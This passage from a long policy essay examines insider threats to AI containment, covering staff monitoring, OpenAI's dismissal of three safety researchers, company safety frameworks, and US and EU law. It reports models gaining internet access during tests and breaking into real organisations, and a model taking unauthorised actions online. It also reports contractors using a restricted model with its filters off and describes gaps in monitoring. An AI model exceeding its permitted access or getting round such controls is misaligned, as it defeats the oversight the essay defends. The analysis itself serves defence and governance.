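| The model's instructions | A scheduled test | A person's prompt unrelated to any test |
| Traffic through the opening | None, or scattered attempts by the model | Regular messages to one destination |
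| The owner of the destination | A public website or known supplier | The employee, a relative or a paying customer |

No single piece of evidence is conclusive. A careful insider can write a believable request and imitate a common mistake, but she will find it harder to hide that the connection carried a model's trading orders to her own account. The company may be able to trace the server, but usually only investigators with legal powers can get the bank records.

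An engineer who finds an accidental hole and keeps quiet is even harder to identify, because she changes nothing. The company would need to record who viewed the setting or tested the route, as well as who edited the setting. It also has to keep these records long enough to investigate slow cases. In a case as slow as Linwei Ding's, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had little left to examine.

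### The dismissals at OpenAI

The staff needed for monitoring are easy to count. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The loss of trust is harder to measure. It became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in a case concerning a suspected leak of information. The case did not involve connecting a model to the internet for money.

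On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint, security staff called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, had leaked the information, and they asked for the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal, some of which had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

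OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and denied that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not published the details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

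All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies that he leaked any to The Information. Each gives a different account of what happened:

- Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. He called the dismissals "pretextual".
- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
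- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that she opened one sensitive message by mistake, and that she reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence that it hasn't published. The case does show that some warning signs are weak evidence. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If leakers were twice as likely as honest staff to use them, finding them on a flagged person's phone would raise the earlier chance of one in twelve only to about 15%. Wang's account, if accurate, also shows that when a company doesn't remove old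 permissions, an honest employee can do something that looks like misconduct.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Earlier that year, the company had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse "anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

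### What happened to outside safety work

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from outside auditors. In their open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed those auditors. On 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

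OpenAI kept working with the auditors, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall well short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. All three dismissed researchers object to the terms. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals made the terms stricter, because OpenAI had also worried about exposing its intellectual property during METR's summer investigation.

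The effect on staff may matter more. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and we have no survey to check his claim against, but one would expect such fear after three sudden dismissals without public reasons. It would affect the auditors directly. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If employees also hold back, Apollo may not learn where to look.

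Fear would also make real insiders harder to catch. A colleague who notices a strange connection will be slower to report it if she thinks investigators might ask for her own phone. Employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey. If fear halved those tips, up to one fraud in eight would no longer be exposed this way, though some would surface later by other means.

### Protecting the people who report

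Much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy is avoidable, because a company can find a connection mostly by watching machines. It can record every change to its network, every message leaving a sandbox and every prompt to a contained model without reading employees' private chats. Those chats matter more when the company is looking for a leak, or for a buyer who has bribed someone. Before asking for an employee's personal phone, the company could require specific evidence and approval from someone outside the security team.

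Written rules would also help. Korbak wants companies to spell out how staff can deal with auditors. Anthropic has done some of this in its agreement with METR, under which employees should share information except in certain categories, such as model architecture. A rule like this protects honest employees who follow it. Written rules should also say which messaging apps are allowed, since a company can't fairly treat a common habit as suspicious after the fact.

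Outsiders can't judge the confidential evidence in the OpenAI dispute, but an independent reviewer could examine it, hear the employee's answer and report whether the evidence supports the dismissal, without publishing secrets. One candidate is the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The three researchers addressed their letter to it, among others. But it is a committee of the foundation's own board, so an outside arbitrator would be more convincing. The employee also needs written reasons, as in the nuclear weapons programme, because she can't answer an accusation that nobody has explained to her.

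AI workers have wanted protected reporting channels for years. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees called for ways to raise concerns internally and publicly without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). A month later, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

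Some evidence suggests that such channels help catch fraud. In the 2022 survey, organisations with hotlines had a median loss of $100,000 and took 12 months to detect a fraud, compared with $200,000 and 18 months for those without. As with ACFE's other comparisons, the difference may arise because organisations with hotlines are better run. The telephone is also no longer the most popular way to report. In 2026, among people who used a formal channel, 46% reported through a web form, 34% by email and 23% by phone.

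Monitoring can reveal who used an anonymous web form to file a report from the company's network. If the system records who opened the page at 3:10 and a report arrives at 3:15, the security team can guess who wrote it. The form should run on an outside server that staff can reach from their own devices, and someone other than the reporter's managers or the security team should read the reports first. An insider could use the form to leak secrets, so its operator would need to be bound to confidentiality. If the operator can reply through the form, they can ask the reporter which machine she saw and when, without learning her name.

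## What do AI companies and laws require, and do the companies' own incentives undercut it?

AI companies' published policies and the new AI laws deal mainly with catastrophes, such as theft of a model's weights or use of a model to build a weapon. An employee who connects a model to a trading account breaks her employer's rules, but most of these policies and laws would cover her only if her scheme could lead to a catastrophe.

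### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The measures that mention human insiders come under one threshold, which covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

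| | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Insiders, both people and AI systems, in all critical AI development | Employees and contractors, up to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |
| Controls | Central logs, which AI searches for worrying behaviour | An internal usage policy, with compartments, controls or monitoring that make it hard to evade |
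| Who it leaves out | Sophisticated insiders and those working for a state, under the current security standard | Nobody: the argument has to hold even for malicious insiders with the highest access |
| Who checks | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases | Ideally, third parties with authority over all the leading developers |
| Not public | Redacted parts of its security goals and risk reports | Each developer's own details |

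The recommendation is much stronger than the plan, particularly because it covers the chief executive, but Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it unilaterally. Both columns are about catastrophic harm. Logs of everything would also record a small trading scheme, but somebody would have to tell the AI that reads them to look for one.

Anthropic (2026) records that the exclusion in the third row dates from May 2025, when the company removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats covered by ASL-3, its name for the set of protections on its more capable models. The term meant employees who had standing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers it had in mind came from large numbers of outsiders getting round a model's safeguards, which implies that the protection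 wasn't needed. By February 2026 it was instead saying that stopping such insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved.

An engineer who can edit a firewall rule but can't access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider in this sense, so the exclusion doesn't apply to her. But the standard is about theft, and she wouldn't be stealing anything by connecting the model to the internet.

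A list of planned controls that Anthropic published in October 2024 fits her case better. It includes multi-party authorisation for access to the weights, fake weights as bait for thieves, and sweeps for listening devices. It also calls for the security team to review every infrastructure change, which should catch a new route to the internet. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

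Outsiders can't easily tell how far any of this has progressed. Anthropic (2026) leaves details of its protections out of the public version of its safety roadmap so as not to help attackers. All full-time employees, including any who might misuse those details, see the complete version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

The company also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, then send it to the board and the Trust. The company must get an outside review only if a model has passed the automation threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at any time. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic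 Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 calls for safeguards that hold against malicious actors "either internal or external", which would cover a bribed engineer. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes possible measures for internal deployments where a model might undermine human control, but that passage covers risk from the model rather than from staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes both frameworks.

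Meta and xAI joined these three companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories agreed to assess their models' risks throughout development, including before and during training where appropriate. That commitment is broad enough to cover insiders but doesn't specify which controls to use on them. thezvi also recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. xAI may still have a separate security team that watches insiders.

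### What the law covers

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same text. The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

| | Theft of weights by an insider | Unauthorised internal use | What the company must report |
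|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes: signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out | Probably, since its definition of "use" includes the company's own | How it uses the model and what security it has; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes: the plan must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders | Only if it could be catastrophic | Risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; critical incidents within 15 days |
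| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | As in California | Risks from internal use, on the same schedule as in California |

The American laws therefore go beyond theft. A developer has to describe how it handles catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But California counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A researcher connecting a model to her brokerage account falls far short of that threshold. The risk might meet it if the model has no safeguards and can break into other companies, even if she only wanted to trade.

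These duties fall on the company, not the employee. Each developer also writes its own plan, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for it. If a company promises two approvals for every network change and then skips one, it may have broken the law, but it hasn't if it never made such a promise. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

The European code is the most explicit about insiders, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The others still have to show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Act also doesn't specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Delaney and colleagues think the code "arguably" covers such use, because signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model in developing or testing other models.

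A connection that a company finds and closes before it hurts anybody would probably not count as a reportable incident under any of these rules.

### Evidence for regulators

Delaney and colleagues wrote their proposal in April 2026 to add details that these laws leave out. They want a company to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, whenever it starts to use a substantially riskier model internally. For insiders, the argument covers means, motive and opportunity. The table's last column applies each of these to an employee who wants money.

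| Part | Evidence the company would report | What it would reveal about a scheme for money |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of how much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Roughly what she could do with it that a paying customer couldn't |
| Motive | Vetting for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules; the number of people flagged as a concern | Very little, since her debts and hopes don't appear in it |
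| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, including to versions with fewer safeguards; logging; required approvals; mock attacks by an insider | How many people could try it, and how likely the company is to notice |

The comparison with public models seems the most useful part. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. During that time, an insider could use a model that nobody outside the company could buy. GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and testing before OpenAI released it. A regulator who received test results at the start of such a period would know how much advantage the model gave insiders in hacking, but not in forecasting or trading, which the proposed tests don't cover.

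Other parts would need changes to deal with this kind of insider. Delaney and colleagues mention grievance, ideology and work for foreign governments among the reasons an employee might turn on the company. They don't list money, although they consider insiders who work with criminals. They suggest counting the people who can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights. A company should also count those who can change the network around the model, because they are the ones who can connect it to the internet.

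They also treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, though it can just as easily result from a lack of monitoring. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 staff, two of whom are dishonest. A company with no monitoring flags nobody, while one using the detector from the earlier example flags about 22 people, so the unmonitored company looks safer on this measure. To interpret the count, a regulator would need to know how often the detector catches a planted insider.

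Most of this would go to regulators in a confidential annex. The material on misbehaving AI would be separate, and the company could summarise it in public. Delaney and colleagues argue that publishing details of access rules, monitoring and vetting would show a malicious insider how to avoid them. They compare the annex to penetration test reports, which companies rarely publish. They accept that an AI might also read a published report, but think it is easier to control what a model sees.

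This is convincing for details such as which traffic sets off an alarm, but less so for simple totals. Disclosing that 40 people can use an unsafeguarded model, rather than 4,000, informs the public and gives an attacker little help. Complete secrecy also weakens deterrence, and a company can announce that it records every network change without explaining how it decides which ones to investigate.

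Delaney and colleagues admit that the value of their proposal depends on whether regulators can assess what companies send them. To keep the reports current, they want companies to send an update within 14 days if an earlier argument no longer holds, and a report every quarter in any case. But an employee could start and finish a scheme between two quarterly reports.

### How practice compares

Anthropic's practice falls well short of some of its promises. Its plan calls for logs of all critical development work, but according to rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the August risk report, the company's after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. An insider who knew about these gaps could act where the monitoring didn't reach.

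The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They then used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took any weights or customer data. The article gives no motive, so this isn't a known case of insiders acting for money, and the contractors did not give the model a new route to the internet. But insiders at a supplier did use a restricted model without permission, which a policy aimed only at theft would not cover.

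Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the flaw had been open for several weeks.

The first incident in which an Anthropic model under test had internet access happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. thezvi reports 141,006 test runs with unintended access, three of which involved break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the access to a wrong setting inside another firm's test environment. A rule that Anthropic's security team must review every change to the company's infrastructure wouldn't necessarily cover that environment.

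Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to an investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Two of their complaints bear directly on containment. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. Under those conditions, an engineer who wanted to connect a model to the internet could make the change as part of routine work. All five said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details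 of many projects unrelated to their jobs, because the company kept most of its code in one place. The amount of code may once have made those details hard to find, but an AI agent can now search it.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps its most sensitive code and its model weights elsewhere under strict controls. Both accounts may be true, since most of the complaints are about the past. The sources are anonymous and some have left the company, but the July break-in at Hugging Face supports what they say about sandboxes. Separate warnings about poor monitoring of new models, which House Democrats raised with OpenAI in October, also support their account.

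It took the Hugging Face attack, years after the first warnings, for OpenAI to move engineers to security work. In a similar earlier episode, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't inform the FBI, according to Fortune (2024), and the public learned of it only in July 2024. The company believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

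### Is the company the larger risk?

An AI company often has more to gain from loosening containment than an employee does, and it can do so openly. The controls in the earlier sections don't address this, because they assume that the company wants its models contained and that an employee might not.

If an executive approves the internet connection that an insider would otherwise have had to open secretly, nobody has broken a rule. The second approver signs because her boss wants her to, the monitoring team adds the address to its list of permitted destinations, and the auditors find complete paperwork. In 2001, Carl Feynman asked whether the board of directors would resist what a contained AI could offer.

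An executive's personal reward can also be larger than any bribe in the criminal adverts. If an early release added 1% to the value of a company worth $500 billion, an executive who owned 0.5% of the shares would gain $25 million on paper. The engineer in the break-even example needed $3.36 million to accept a 50% chance of losing her job and shares, whereas the executive would run no risk of detection because she would be acting openly. These figures are invented, but companies do face pressure to move quickly. Reuters notes that extra security can slow down AI development and could complicate the huge share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

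Competition makes it harder for any one company to resist the incentive to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic gives this as the reason for rewriting its policy, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but every company can use it at the same time.

Competition can also lead a company to keep a powerful model in-house. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. thezvi reports that Anthropic already has a model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it intends to use only internally. An insider has more to sell when the gap between internal and public models is wider.

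Executives who cut monitoring to move faster also make insider schemes more tempting, because employees are less likely to be caught. If the engineer's chance of detection falls from 50% to 10%, the gain she needs to make the scheme worthwhile drops to about a ninth of what it was.

The record of 2026 fits this objection better than it fits the idea of bribed engineers. The known escapes happened during training and testing that the companies had ordered, on a scale that no single employee could match. But most of them seem to have come from haste or carelessness, and there is no evidence that an executive in these cases knowingly approved an unsafe connection to make money. The comparison is also lopsided, because a company may disclose an accident, while an insider tries to hide her scheme.

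An executive who wants to ship a model early still has some reason to keep its safeguards, because she wants customers to be able to use it without causing a scandal. Someone who bribes an engineer to connect a contained model to the internet may be paying specifically for a version without safeguards. One such connection could do more harm than releasing a model a month too soon, even if it is much less likely.

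Approval determines who is responsible for a connection, but the model can still misbehave once connected. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Boards, auditors, fines and pauses

A board can overrule an executive if it finds out in time. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Requiring their approval makes sense here, because this is the argument that competition makes most tempting. In other cases, they learn of the decision after the chief executive has made it. At OpenAI, Reuters reported, some staff who took their concerns to the board weren't reassured. Directors also can't check thousands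 of network settings, so they can stop a reckless policy much more easily than a reckless exception to the rules.

A company could catch exceptions by making its executives follow the same procedure as everyone else. If a chief executive wanted to connect a contained model to the internet, the request would go to an approver outside her chain of command, and the log would go to the board. Anthropic in effect recommends this when it says that controls should bind even the chief executive. The arrangement is weak because she can probably dismiss the approver.

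Outside auditors don't have that problem, though they can lose a client. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and it wants to avoid firms that depend entirely on AI developers for their income. It gives reviewers 30 days to comment and lets them publish their disagreements. These are good terms, but the company seldom has to commission such a review. OpenAI's outside assessors can't read Slack, which might well contain evidence of a hurried approval. Auditors are most likely to expose risks that a company has written down and accepted, and will rarely see decisions made in informal conversation.

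Liability works even when nobody inside the company objects, but so far the fixed penalties look small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Suppose a company skips a promised check, releases a model a week earlier and earns an extra $50 million. Becker's original formula fits this case because the company keeps the money. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still come out $49 million ahead. A lawsuit over real damage could cost far more. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the threat of such suits gives a company a reason to control both its executives and its engineers. But the threat is weak where victims can't trace the harm, or where the company expects to have sold its shares before a court reaches a verdict.

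AI companies don't always choose speed. The best evidence is their recent slowdowns, such as OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 from general release. According to rud.is, Anthropic first sold the public a version of the same model with broader safeguards. Each of these decisions presumably cost money.

The September pause came after a model had reached the internet, so it shows only that OpenAI will react to a failure. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because the warning came from its own safety tests before the public had the model. A cynic could answer that a model that fails such tests would be a bad product anyway, and that regulators, Congress and the press were all watching OpenAI by then. We can't tell from one case whether OpenAI would have made the same choice under less scrutiny, or with a rival about to release something better.

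Anthropic's written commitment to delay has a similar limit. If it develops a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company could still pause then, but that is when pausing would hurt it most.
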